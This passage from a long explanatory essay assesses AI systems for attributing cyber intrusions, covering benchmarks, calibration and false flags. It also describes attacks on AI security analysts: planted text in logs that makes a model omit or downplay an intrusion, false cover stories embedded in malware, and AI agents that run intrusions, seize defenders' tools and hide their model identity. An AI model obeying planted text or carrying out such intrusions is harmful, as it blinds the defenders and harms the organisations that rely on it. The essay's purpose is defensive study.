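More data may not help if the features are poor. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) simulated eight attackers with twelve campaigns each and described every campaign with 24 features, such as time zone, tools and use of anonymising networks. Campaigns by the same attacker had an average similarity of 0.848, compared with 0.802 for different attackers. Weinberg's method, which accumulates evidence across campaigns, identified the right attacker 30.7% of the time. A simpler method that compared each campaign with an average profile was right 43.2% of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Because the data is simulated, the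 overlap between attackers partly reflects how Weinberg designed them. The similarity score also gives rare features no extra weight, which may have made the attackers look more alike.

### Measured merges and splits

ADAPT has the best published results for grouping real files by campaign. Saha, Blasco and colleagues tested it on files drawn from a set of 230 from 22 known campaigns. For programs, its precision was 93% and its recall (the share of files from the same campaign that it grouped together) was 92%. For documents, the figures were 95% and 94%.

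The recall figures are less reassuring than they look because they don't measure false splits, where one campaign's files are divided among several clusters. Each cluster gets the label of the campaign that most of its files belong to, and a file counts as correct if its true campaign matches that label. If ADAPT put half of a campaign's files in one cluster and half in another, both clusters could get the right label, and the split wouldn't lower the score. A system that gave every file its own cluster would score 100%. ADAPT can't have benefited much from this, because it sorted the programs into only 18 clusters.

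When ADAPT grouped a larger collection by attacker, it wrongly put some files from Gamaredon, WizardSpider and APT29 together. The files had no usable information about infrastructure, and all mentioned the standard locations of programs such as PowerShell, which are the same on most Windows computers. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that many groups use, can cause similar merges. ADAPT also wrongly split the Andromeda campaign because its older files were packed (their contents were disguised by another program) and a newer one wasn't.

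People make these mistakes too. Analysts first assigned one set of files to either Sidewinder or Donot, two groups active in South Asia. Further investigation linked the files to a third group, Transparent Tribe, which had reused some of the same code. Attackers may also copy features on purpose, which is a separate problem.

### SOC-bench and the Lotus Blossom demonstration

Cai and colleagues want to test whether AI can recognise a campaign while it is still under way. Their planned test, SOC-bench, is modelled on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator. At each stage, for example every 30 minutes, the system must choose one of three labels. "Isolated" means one machine is affected, "localized" covers several signals on one machine or a closely connected pair, and "campaign-scale" requires clear links across several machines.

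The system must cite specific log entries for its answer. A correct label earns three points with good evidence and two with thin evidence. These judgements are worth 39 of 100 points. Recognising whether the activity looks like ransomware is worth another 39, and a summary that connects the evidence is worth 22.

This would be a useful test of whether a system revises its conclusions at the right time, but the March 2026 paper gives only a design, and nobody appears to have published results since. The design covers one attack on one company and excludes all other periods, so it can't show how often a system would wrongly report a campaign in a month of unrelated events. Journalists and officials have written extensively about Colonial Pipeline, so a model might also recognise the attack from its training data.

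Vendors' demonstrations tend to use easier cases. In Elastic's *Speeding APT Attack Confirmation with Attack Discovery, Workflows, and Agent Builder*, software picks five related alerts out of more than 30 and groups them as one attack on one machine. An AI agent then checks the malicious file's hash in an online database, searches the logs and confirms the attack. The attack matches a campaign by Lotus Blossom, which Elastic describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had hijacked updates for the text editor Notepad++ to install a hidden program called Chrysalis.

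Rapid7, a security company, had already published its investigation of that campaign, so Elastic's system only had to match the evidence to a known answer. That is useful when an executive asks whether the company is affected, but it doesn't show that the system could have discovered the campaign. Elastic doesn't report how often the system wrongly merges separate campaigns or splits a single one. In the demonstration, the system examined one hour of alerts at a time, while the campaign lasted about six months. A system set up that way could easily miss connections between alerts that arrive days apart.

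## Can AI name the attacker?

Once an AI analyst has linked an intrusion to earlier ones, it can reuse the name that human analysts gave the attackers behind them. Elastic's system attributed an intrusion to Lotus Blossom this way. Researchers have also tested whether a model can work out the name itself. *AURA*, a system from June 2025, ranked the right group first out of more than 150 in 63% of cases. However, the test included few cases, and the evidence came from people who had already solved them.

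### From evidence to a name

AURA works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the available material and lists the TTPs, indicators, malware, tools and dates in a fixed format.
2. The system searches a library of 2,199 past threat reports for passages similar to that list. A separate agent judges whether the passages are relevant, and if they aren't, the system can search the web.
3. Another model compares the evidence with the passages and names the most likely group and a second candidate.
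4. The same model writes a justification that points to the matching details.

In one example, AURA was given evidence of a campaign against Indian government and defence organisations that used a Pakistani programme providing laptops to young people as a lure. The evidence included phishing, PowerShell, web addresses resembling the Indian government's, and a malicious program called Crimson RAT. AURA correctly named APT36, also known as Transparent Tribe. The mention of Crimson RAT may have made this much easier, because APT36 is known for using it.

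Mistakes in the first step affect everything after it, and models make many. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. GPT-4o, which AURA uses for extraction, found 23% of the 1,565 TTPs that experts had labelled in published articles, and 28% of the TTPs it listed were correct. For an article describing ten techniques, it would typically list about eight, of which two would be right. The smaller reasoning model o3-mini was somewhat more precise, with 35% correct, but found only 18% of the labelled TTPs.

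Models have similar trouble with raw evidence. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three models on 45 sandbox reports, which record what a malicious file does on an isolated test machine. In 21 of them, the file used masquerading, which means disguising something malicious as something ordinary, and all three models missed it. For ten other techniques, every model both missed real uses and reported uses that weren't there.

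If AURA's lists of techniques are this poor, its correct answers probably depend more on malware names, targets and web addresses than on attackers' habits. That would make it less useful for identifying an intruder like Dana's, who used no malware.

### Thirty solved cases

AURA's test used 30 threat reports. These are the results for the two best models:

| Model | Right group, first guess | Right group, two guesses | Right nation, first guess | Right nation, two guesses |
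|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 (63%) | 22 (73%) | 26 (87%) | 28 (93%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 (53%) | 20 (67%) | 25 (83%) | 30 (100%) |

With so few cases, GPT-4o's true rate for naming the group first could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%. The scoring was also generous, because each model had three attempts at a case and needed only one to be correct. If GPT-4o succeeded on only one attempt in each of its 19 correct cases, a single answer would have been right 21% of the time. The real figure is probably well above that, since models tend to repeat their answers. But when the three answers differ, an analyst with an unsolved case can't tell which one to keep.

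To avoid giving away the answers, AURA turned off web search and used test reports meant to postdate the models' training data. The second precaution seems to have been incomplete. One test report, from the security company Trend Micro, dates from January 2024, but Anthropic says Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ends in April 2024. GPT-4o's ends in October 2023, so its result doesn't have that particular problem.

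A bigger problem is that GPT-4o extracted the evidence from finished threat reports. Before a company publishes such a report, its analysts discard irrelevant records, decide which indicators belong together, name the malware and identify the victims. They have usually also decided who did it, which may influence what they include. The AURA paper also doesn't describe removing group names or aliases from the extracted evidence. So the 63% measures how well AURA recovers a published attribution from evidence that people have already organised. Dana's SOC would instead start with a stolen password, a few addresses and an upload to a commercial storage site.

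The higher scores for nations are not very surprising, because far fewer nations than groups are plausible answers, and the victims often suggest one. For example, a campaign against the Indian military that mentions a Pakistani government scheme points towards Pakistan before anyone looks at the malware.

When AURA names the wrong group, it can still get the country right. For the Trend Micro report, it ranked APT29 first and the correct group, APT28, second. In another case, it chose Kimsuky over Lazarus, both of which are North Korean. The AURA paper treats such errors as evidence of robustness. That is fair if the goal is to decide which country to investigate, but APT28 and APT29 belong to different Russian intelligence services, and a SOC that prepares for the wrong one could look for the wrong tools.

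AURA's justifications don't help much in spotting these errors. For APT29, it cited phishing, the use of valid accounts and attacks on governments, which would fit many groups. GPT-4o gave the justifications average scores above 8.5 out of 10 for fluency, coherence and informativeness, but it didn't grade whether they were true.

### Why other tests give such different scores

GPT-4o scored 63% in AURA and 40% in *CyLens*. GPT-5 scored 89% in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a September 2025 study that treats attribution as choosing from a list of candidates. These scores don't show steady progress, because GPT-5 chose from a short list while AURA's models had more than 150 groups to choose from, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 65% on the same task as GPT-5. Choosing between campaigns was harder even for GPT-5, which got 71% right.

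The answer keys differ too. In one CyLens case, the answer key gives Mirai as the "threat actor" behind attacks that exploited a flaw called Log4Shell. GPT-o1 answered that it was an "outside attacker", which CyLens treats as a failure. That answer was vague, but "Mirai" doesn't identify an attacker either. Mirai is a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, and its source code has been public since 2016, so anyone could have been running it.

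Scoring rules can matter more than the choice of model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined two public tests of attacker attribution using ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One test can be scored strictly or under a lenient rule that gives credit for aliases (such as Fancy Bear for APT28) and related groups. In the other, answers are marked only right or wrong. Differences between these rules changed a model's score by up to 70 percentage points. The models' rankings also differed considerably between the two tests, with an agreement of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

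Fancy Bear is another name for APT28, so a strict scoring rule that marks it wrong tests word choice more than attribution. A rule that gives credit for related groups is too lenient, because it could count AURA's confusion of APT28 and APT29 as a success. Buyers who see only a percentage can't tell which rule was used.

### What leads models to the wrong group

The September 2025 study sorted models' failures by cause. Its rates for each cause cover all kinds of threat intelligence work, not just attribution, and one failure can have several causes.

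| Cause | General-purpose models | Security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading association | 20.4% of cases | 11.6% |
| Contradictory sources | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Failure to generalise to new threats | 33.7% | 31.1% |

One agent wrongly blamed QakBot, a malware operation, for traffic from a European financial network because the indicators looked similar. The infrastructure belonged to another operation, IcedID. In a second case, the sources disagreed, and the agent linked a single incident to two separate criminal groups, TA577 and TA551. The study also describes an agent that failed to generalise and expected an older attack tool after the attackers had switched to a newer one.

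The security agents did better than the general models on the first two causes but barely better on the third. Within that category, failures on patterns the model had not seen before rose from 22.3% to 28.3%. Access to more reports can help a model resolve a contradiction, but not recognize a pattern that nobody has written about yet.

Models also describe attackers less accurately than root causes, even when the article identifies the group. Chen and colleagues asked models to describe both for 412 articles. On a five-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4o scored 1.5 for threat actors and 3.5 for root causes, and o3-mini scored 3.7 and 4.6. A language model did the grading, but human experts agreed with it more than 95% of the time after two rounds of corrections. Many of the weak answers were incomplete rather than wrong. For example, one model described WIRTE, a group active in the Middle East,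 in a single sentence about its links to Hamas, while the experts wanted its history, methods and usual victims.

### Whether the model's confidence means anything

A system that names the right attacker 63% of the time could still be useful if people could tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

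The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bands by confidence and adds up the gaps:

error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a system names an attacker in 100 cases. It is 95% confident in 60 of them, but only 42 of those answers, or 70%, are right. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24, or 60%, right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.15. An analyst could trust the 60% figure but should treat "95% confident" as meaning about 70%.

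*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measured how well GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy, using the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The test used 350 threat reports on 86 groups, averaging about 3,000 words each. The task was easier than attribution because the model only had to find which group a report blamed. GPT-4o had a precision of 87% and a calibration error of 0.16. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, lowered precision to 68% and raised the calibration error to 0.25.

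Mezzi and colleagues gave three models a group's name and description and asked them to name its country. The models were right 70% to 78% of the time. GPT-4o's calibration error on this task was 0.19, and adding a few worked examples to the instructions raised it to 0.38.

The researchers also repeated each task ten times, with settings meant to make the answers as stable as possible. They call the models inconsistent, though average scores varied by at most 2 percentage points for reading reports and 6 points for recalling facts about groups. Similar averages could still hide a lot of inconsistency, because two runs can each get 70 cases out of 100 right without getting the same 70 right. An analyst who asks twice about one intrusion could therefore get two different answers.

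All of these models are now old. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models on the same collection of reports and asked them to state their confidence. Two low-cost models had calibration errors of 0.53 to 0.94 across attacker groups, software flaws and attack techniques. GPT-6.1 Sol, a more expensive model, did no better.

These numbers look bad partly because the scoring is strict. The models listed nearly every group that a report mentioned, while the answer key contained only the main one. Qian estimates that 66% of the false answers, counting all three kinds, were background mentions, 20% were relevant but missing from the key, and only 1% had no support in the text. Language models did the labelling, and no human has yet checked a sample. So these models rarely invent a name. Their more common error, which needs a different fix, is to treat a group that the report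 discusses as part of the incident.

Asking a model the same question five times and counting how often a name recurs gave a better measure of confidence. On the larger part of the data, it reduced the calibration error for groups from 0.53 in one model and 0.65 in the other to about 0.25 in both. But a name can recur because something in the text prompts it each time. When Qian ranked group names by how often they recurred, 11 of the top 13 were wrong. Qian also added one sentence to each of 45 reports, attributing the attack to a different organisation. One low-cost model accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and the other in 96%, still with high confidence. A careless sentence in a real threat report could presumably mislead a model in the same way.

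Good calibration alone wouldn't show an analyst which answers to check. A system that attached "63% confident" to every one of GPT-4o's answers in AURA would have been perfectly calibrated on that test, but its scores wouldn't have separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

### When the attacker isn't on the list

AURA always names a group from its known set, so it can't be right when the attacker is new. If 20 of 100 intrusions came from groups that nobody had described, it would name the wrong group for those 20 even if it got the other 80 right.

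Confidence scores can make this worse, because a system that includes only known groups has to divide 100% among them. Suppose the evidence in a case would appear in 2% of group A's intrusions, 1% of group B's and almost none of any other known group's. If A and B seemed equally likely at the start, the system will give A a score of 67%, even though A's intrusions rarely leave such evidence. If "unknown group" is added as a third option, equally likely at the start, and 3% of unknown groups' intrusions would leave such evidence, A's score falls to 33% and "unknown group" leads with 50%. The 3% is hard to estimate, but leaving the option out means assuming it is zero.

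Researchers have known about the problem of unknown groups for years but mostly haven't dealt with it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) found only one method that could recognise such a group.

The simplest approach is to reject answers below some level of confidence. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) tried this on a related problem, recognising programmers from short pieces of their code. When the code came from programmers outside the set of suspects, the system's confidence was usually below 20% and never above 23%. A threshold slightly above 23% would have rejected all of these samples, but it would have missed some mistakes about programmers inside the set, where confidence in a wrong answer reached 75%.

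This is encouraging, but the method worked because the classifier's confidence dropped on code by an unfamiliar programmer. Qian's results suggest that a language model's stated confidence might not drop in the same way. Attackers also sometimes imitate one another, which those programmers had no reason to do.

A useful system would also distinguish attacks by an unknown group from attacks with too little evidence to attribute. If several firms found the same custom malware and it matched no earlier case, analysts could reasonably open a new cluster and give it a provisional label. Dana's intruder left so little evidence that nobody can tell who it was, and it could even be a group the SOC already knows.

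Testing for this wouldn't be difficult. Someone could delete every report on APT36 from AURA's library, give AURA evidence from an APT36 campaign and see whether it still named a group with confidence. The model might have learned about APT36 in training, so a group that first appeared after the training data ended would make a better test.

### What people use besides logs

Human investigators can get evidence that no log contains, though they aren't necessarily better at comparing techniques. In Dana's case, the storage company has records of which email address the intruder used to open the account, how they paid, and where they logged in from on other days. Police can demand these records with a court order. The intruder may have been careful on the night of the theft but careless when opening the account. An intelligence agency might also have intercepted a conversation about the drawings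 or have a source inside the group.

Victims and motives also help identify an attacker. If the same intruder broke into three other firms, and all four design parts for the same submarine, the list of likely sponsors gets much shorter. A model can make this comparison if somebody tells it who the other victims are. But motive alone is weak evidence, because several governments may want the same drawings, and a criminal may steal them to sell to any of those governments.

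Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as reducing uncertainty at three levels, not as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have run it. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Specialists at each level depend on the others. For instance, a political analyst may know that a government has a reason to steal the drawings, which can help the technical team decide what to look for next. The strength of the resulting judgement depends on the time and skill available and on how careful the attacker was.

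An honest report on Dana's case might therefore express high confidence that the same intruder attacked another firm, moderate confidence in the name of the group, and low confidence that a particular state ordered it. Each step adds doubt. If investigators are 90% sure of the group and 80% sure that it works for a certain state, and have no other evidence about the state, they can be only 72% sure that the intrusion came from a group working for that state. They should be less sure still that the state ordered this particular theft. AURA ranks two candidates but doesn't estimate how much more likely the first one is. It justifies its choices without weighing the evidence, and its designers suggest adding confidence scores in the future.

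### Attribution from a provider's own records

If an attacker uses an AI company's model to carry out an intrusion, the company has a record of the instructions. Earlier investigators did not have this kind of evidence.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that it was sponsored by the Chinese state.

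Most victims see only what an intruder does on their own machines. Anthropic could see one operation across many targets and link the accounts involved. It could also see the operators' instructions and their cover story that they worked for a security firm doing legitimate tests. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, but Anthropic presents the attribution as its own assessment, so this isn't an example of a model naming an attacker.

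The published evidence is mostly about how the attack worked. Anthropic described its stages, estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and explained where people still made decisions. It published no indicators of compromise and didn't say what evidence linked the attack to the Chinese state. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the lack of indicators, and others asked what the attribution was based on.

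Indicators would have let other organisations search their own logs for signs of the group, and let other security companies check whether they already tracked GTG-1002 under a different name. They probably wouldn't have settled whether a state was behind the group. The best evidence for that may be in the account records, which Anthropic could have good reasons to keep private, such as to avoid showing other groups how to evade detection.

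Readers therefore must largely trust the report's most serious claim, which comes from a company with a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. Rid and Buchanan argue for publishing more detail than investigators usually like to, partly because outsiders can then find mistakes and improve the attribution. If publishing the details would expose too much, an independent investigator could examine the account records in confidence and report whether they support the conclusion.

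## Can attackers mislead the analysis?

Most tests of attribution use evidence that nobody has tampered with. Real attackers can copy another group's traces, blend in by using the same AI tools as everyone else, or plant text in the logs to influence the model that reads them. Attackers were copying traces long before AI analysts existed. In one well-known case, the copied traces produced a perfect match in an automated system, and people uncovered the forgery because they distrusted the match.

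### The forged header in Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer temporarily paralysed IT systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, before the opening ceremony, as Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) recounts. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, the malware also hit two ski resort hotels, a supplier of ski resort software, and the IT company Atos in France.

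The clues pointed to different countries. SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found signs of both Lazarus, from North Korea, and APT28, from Russia. Intezer, which specialises in recognising reused code, found links to China. Some of the similarities revealed very little about who was responsible. Two of the malware's components shared code with other malware only because their programmers had started from Mimikatz, an open-source tool for stealing passwords.

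The best clue was in the component that wiped files. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record, called a Rich header, of the tools used to build most Windows programs. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as saying that the wiper's header was a 100% match with earlier Lazarus malware and matched no other file the company knew, malicious or harmless. Good matching software gives rare features extra weight, so an AI analyst would have had good reason to name Lazarus.

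Kaspersky's researchers explain on the company's Securelist blog how they found the forgery. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, which Microsoft released in 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows file that didn't exist then, and it began with startup code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 version had a completely different header. Somebody must have copied the wiper's header from a Lazarus file.

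Another copy of the wiper supported this. Someone in France uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack, and its Rich header looked genuine. Its timestamp was 10:42, less than two hours after the attack on the hotels. Kaspersky thinks the attackers built this version in a hurry and forgot to forge the header.

Kaspersky had noticed the match with Lazarus on February 13 but didn't announce a connection, because it seemed too good to be true. Other analysts were cautious too. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* pointed out that the mixture of code from different groups might be a sign of a false flag. AURA always names a group, so it couldn't have withheld judgment as these analysts did.

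Exposing the forgery didn't identify the attackers. SBS reports that Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk was certain the attackers had planted the header but didn't know who they were. The forgery didn't strictly clear Lazarus either, since a group could plant a clumsy copy of its own work to look framed. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

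### What copying does to a match

In the earlier example, a custom tool appeared in 30% of group A's intrusions and 0.1% of others, so finding it raised the probability of a connection from 10% to about 97%. Now suppose 5% of other attackers copy the tool. The likelihood ratio falls from 300 to 30/5, or 6. The starting odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

If c is the share of other intrusions that contain a copy of the tool, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 30% divided by c, however rare the tool would be without the copies.

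So when attackers may be copying each other, rarity alone is a poor guide to how much a feature should count. Attackers can learn from published reports which features investigators find distinctive, and those are the most worth copying. An obscure server setting that no report mentions could be better evidence than a famous piece of malware. The effort needed to copy a feature also matters. An attacker can paste a header into a file in minutes, but imitating a group's exact commands and working habits for six months would be much harder.

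There is little evidence that language models can recognise false flags. In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, GPT-5 was good at linking intrusions to actors but had an F1 score of only 0.68 at judging whether a trace was intentionally misleading. F1 combines precision with the share of false flags the model caught, and a perfect score is 1. If half the traces were false flags, a program that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50, and one specialised security model scored 0.29.

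The same study attributes failures to deliberately reused indicators in only 2.8% of cases with general-purpose models and 0.9% with security agents. These low rates are reassuring only if such reuse was common in the test data, because otherwise the systems had few chances to be misled.

Software could still help a lot with forgeries like the one in Olympic Destroyer. Once people know that a header can contradict the code below it, a program can check every new file for that contradiction. This check won't catch a forger who copies something other than the header.

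### When attackers use the same AI

Attackers already share AI tools. In TechRadar's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense*, an executive at the security company DreamGroup describes a campaign against government organisations in Asia in which attackers ran up to eight AI agents at once and compromised 85 employee accounts. They built their system on Hermes and OpenClaw, two frameworks anyone can download. If many groups use the same frameworks, their intrusions might start to look alike.

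*Synthetic APTs*, published in June 2026, tested this idea and concluded that AI fundamentally undermines attribution by TTPs. In each of 20 experiments, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 played one of five known groups and had about five and a half hours to break into a simulated network. Another AI agent defended the network and had a 30-minute head start. The attacker won all 10 experiments on an enterprise network but achieved very little in the 10 on a military network, which had stricter barriers between its parts.

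The researchers then measured what share of the techniques each agent had used on the enterprise network were in its assigned group's ATT&CK profile. They call this share precision, and it ranged from 55% to 80%. Each row of the table combines two experiments.

| Group played | Techniques used | Found in the group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
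| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The paper draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. It argues that anyone can now impersonate a known group by giving an AI agent that group's profile, but also that AI agents all behave alike whatever profile they get. If they all behave alike, the impersonation isn't working. The paper partly concedes this, saying that the agents' traces barely resemble their assigned profiles and that the imitation is "too generic".

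The evidence for impersonation is weak. The researchers wrote each agent's instructions from the group's ATT&CK page and then scored the agent against the same catalogue. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can follow a public profile, which a real forger could also read. But they measured each agent's precision only against its own group, and none of the 20 experiments used an agent with no group assigned. Many groups guess passwords and use PowerShell, so such an agent might also have scored well.

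The paper names three behaviours, each as specific to one group's agents, but its own results show agents playing other groups doing all three. APT28's agents logged in with stolen password hashes, APT29's tricked a central server into handing over its password hashes, and APT41's captured passwords through Linux's login system. Stolen hashes, for example, also appear in the experiments with APT41, APT44 and Lazarus.

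Precision also doesn't account for the techniques an agent left out. The agents used only 4% to 34% of the techniques in their groups' profiles that were possible on the networks. None of them got in through targeted phishing, wrote custom malware, encrypted its communications with the machines it controlled, or covered its tracks. An experienced analyst who expected APT29, a group with a reputation for stealth, would probably be suspicious of an intruder who scanned the network and guessed passwords. No analyst took part in the test, so a profile match of 80% doesn't show that an agent would have fooled one.

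The evidence that AI-run attacks look alike is somewhat stronger. All 20 agents began by scanning for machines, looking for network services, and guessing passwords. In 8 of the 10 enterprise experiments, the agent also took over Velociraptor, the defenders' tool for managing their machines, and used it to send commands. No profile included this, and nobody had told the agents to do it.

But Velociraptor had preset passwords that gave the agents an easy way in, and a human intruder might well have taken it over too. All the attackers used the same model in the same framework, so the result could reflect that combination or the design of the network. The researchers acknowledge these limits. Their preliminary test with a second framework reproduced distinctive behaviour for only two of the five groups. The second framework's developers, PurpleAILAB, include two of the paper's co-authors.

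The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which builds agents like these and made the smaller model that defended the network in half the experiments. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. The company would benefit from a dramatic result, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but practitioners disagree about how serious the problem is. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security says that sophisticated false flags used to require a lot of expertise and resources, and that AI can make imitation easier. Sherrod DeGrippo of Unit 42 expects analysts to need new methods but thinks attribution will always matter. TrendAI's *Do security blogs enable vibe coded cybercrime* examined malware that AI writes from published security reports. It concludes that copycat campaigns complicate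 attribution but don't defeat sophisticated analysis. That conclusion suits TrendAI's interests as a security vendor.

"Collapse" seems too strong, because lists of techniques were already poor at separating groups before attackers used AI agents. If AI agents also start producing identical commands and settings, it would become much harder to tell groups apart, and *Synthetic APTs* gives some reason to expect this.

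### Recognising the attacker's software

Shared AI tools may also leave their own traces. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that help defenders identify the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that runs the model's commands. To get the passwords that a decoy seems to offer, an attacking agent must state which model it uses and write short texts, such as a reason for requesting access.

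Agents often give a false name, usually that of an older model, but in tests of this method, 89% of runs revealed the true name at some point. If an agent gives no usable name, software compares its writing with samples from known models. Together, the two methods picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time.

Harnesses need different tests because they have less influence on what an agent writes. For example, a decoy can delay its answer to measure how long the harness waits before timing out, or hand out a fake password to test whether it comes back partly hidden. Such tests identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

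Pasquini and colleagues also told agents to hide which model they used. The agents then no longer named their model reliably, but their writing still helped to identify it. This is good evidence that some AI-run attacks can be told apart.

Identifying the software used in an attack does not identify the attacker. In the campaign that DreamGroup described, the method might have identified Hermes or OpenClaw, which thousands of people could be using. An attacker could also choose a rival's favourite model as a false flag. The method works only if the intruder enters a decoy, and attackers can learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite one attack agent that identified open-source decoys 97% of the time after its instructions listed the signs to look for.

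### Text planted in the evidence

Intruders write some of the evidence, because logs may record text they enter, such as the username in a failed login, a requested web address, or a file name. An AI analyst reads this text alongside its real instructions. If an intruder puts a message to the model in one of these fields, the model may follow it as an instruction or treat it as a colleague's note. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

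Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how well text planted in logs can mislead a language model. They planted four kinds of text in simulated logs and had GPT-4o mini classify the events, summarise them or recommend a response. Each combination of task, kind of text and protection included 120 malicious log entries. An attack succeeded if, for example, the model called a malicious event harmless, left it out of a summary or recommended doing nothing about it.

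| Protection | Classification | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and a filter for suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of possible answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages understate the danger because they include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked, and a real attacker would choose a more effective one. The most effective of the four kinds spoiled 96% of summaries without protection, 38% when the model could choose only from fixed answers, and 27% with the filter.

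Manipulated summaries are hard to notice. The most effective text made the model leave the attack out, describe it mildly or conclude that nobody needed to act. It almost never made the model explicitly call an attack harmless, so a SOC that searched its summaries for "harmless" verdicts would miss nearly all of these cases.

The results come from one small, old model, which had no tools and read artificial logs. Newer models may be harder to mislead. An AI analyst with tools could also check a suspicious claim, though Pandey and Bhujang expect that access to tools would give attackers more to exploit. The model also read each log entry separately. Real intrusions usually leave several entries, so an attacker might have to mislead the model about all of them. But if the model reads many entries together, one planted text could affect its analysis of the whole incident.

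Models have become better at ignoring crude commands. Pandey and Bhujang's simulation, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in unprotected classification, but GPT-4o mini never followed one. *ALIBI* (2026) describes a similar result with Skynet, real malware from 2025 that contained instructions meant for AI systems. The model detected the instructions and did not follow them.

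In a subtler attack, *ALIBI* adds a believable false story to a malicious file. The story presents the program as legitimate security software and gives innocent explanations for its suspicious features. It contains no instructions, so a model can follow its real instructions perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict. Like the forged header in Olympic Destroyer, the story gives the investigator false evidence.

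Criminals already write text for AI systems to read. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports Google's finding that a group called TeamPCP put malicious prompts in its malware. The group also altered the descriptions of open-source software so that AI assistants would recommend harmful packages. The same approach could work on an AI SOC analyst, though these assistants weren't SOC analysts.

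### Protecting the investigation

A SOC can reduce the risk by treating log text as data, never as instructions. Its software can label every field with its source and who could have written it, and keep that label visible to the model and the analyst. Pandey and Bhujang also want the model to cite the fields that support any verdict of "harmless". A reviewer can then see at once if the only support is a username that the intruder typed.

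Labels don't fully protect a model. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which covers AI agents that manage networks, cites research in which attackers got past several defences by adapting to them. Labels also do little against false stories like *ALIBI*'s, because a model can correctly treat a statement as data and still believe it.

Limiting permissions reduces the damage when the model is fooled. An AI analyst that can only read logs can't delete evidence or disable accounts, whatever planted text tells it to do. If it can disable accounts, an attacker might plant evidence against the firm's own administrators to get them locked out during the attack. Permission to close alerts is also dangerous, because the attacker usually wants the firm not to respond. For serious alerts, Pandey and Bhujang would treat the model's output only as advice. They would also let the model recommend inaction only if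 software can verify the supporting evidence.

To catch a false story, the AI analyst has to check it against something the attacker couldn't have written. Suppose Dana's intruder had named the archive of drawings "storage_migration" to make the theft look like planned IT work. The AI analyst should look for the migration in the IT department's schedule, or ask somebody there. If a file is labeled as security software, the SOC can check whether the company ever bought or installed it. Asking a second model to read the same log isn't an independent check, because both models would be reading the same false information.

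An attacker may also control the SOC's own tools. In *Synthetic APTs*, agents took over Velociraptor, a system that defenders use to examine their machines. An intruder in that position could alter or hide evidence before any AI analyst saw it. Keeping a copy of the logs where the network's administrator accounts can't change them would help. So would replacing preset passwords on security tools, which the researchers found to be the most effective defensive action in all 20 experiments.

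## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face used AI to notice the intrusion and work out what had happened. The agents were run by OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack, but Hugging Face didn't yet know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16.

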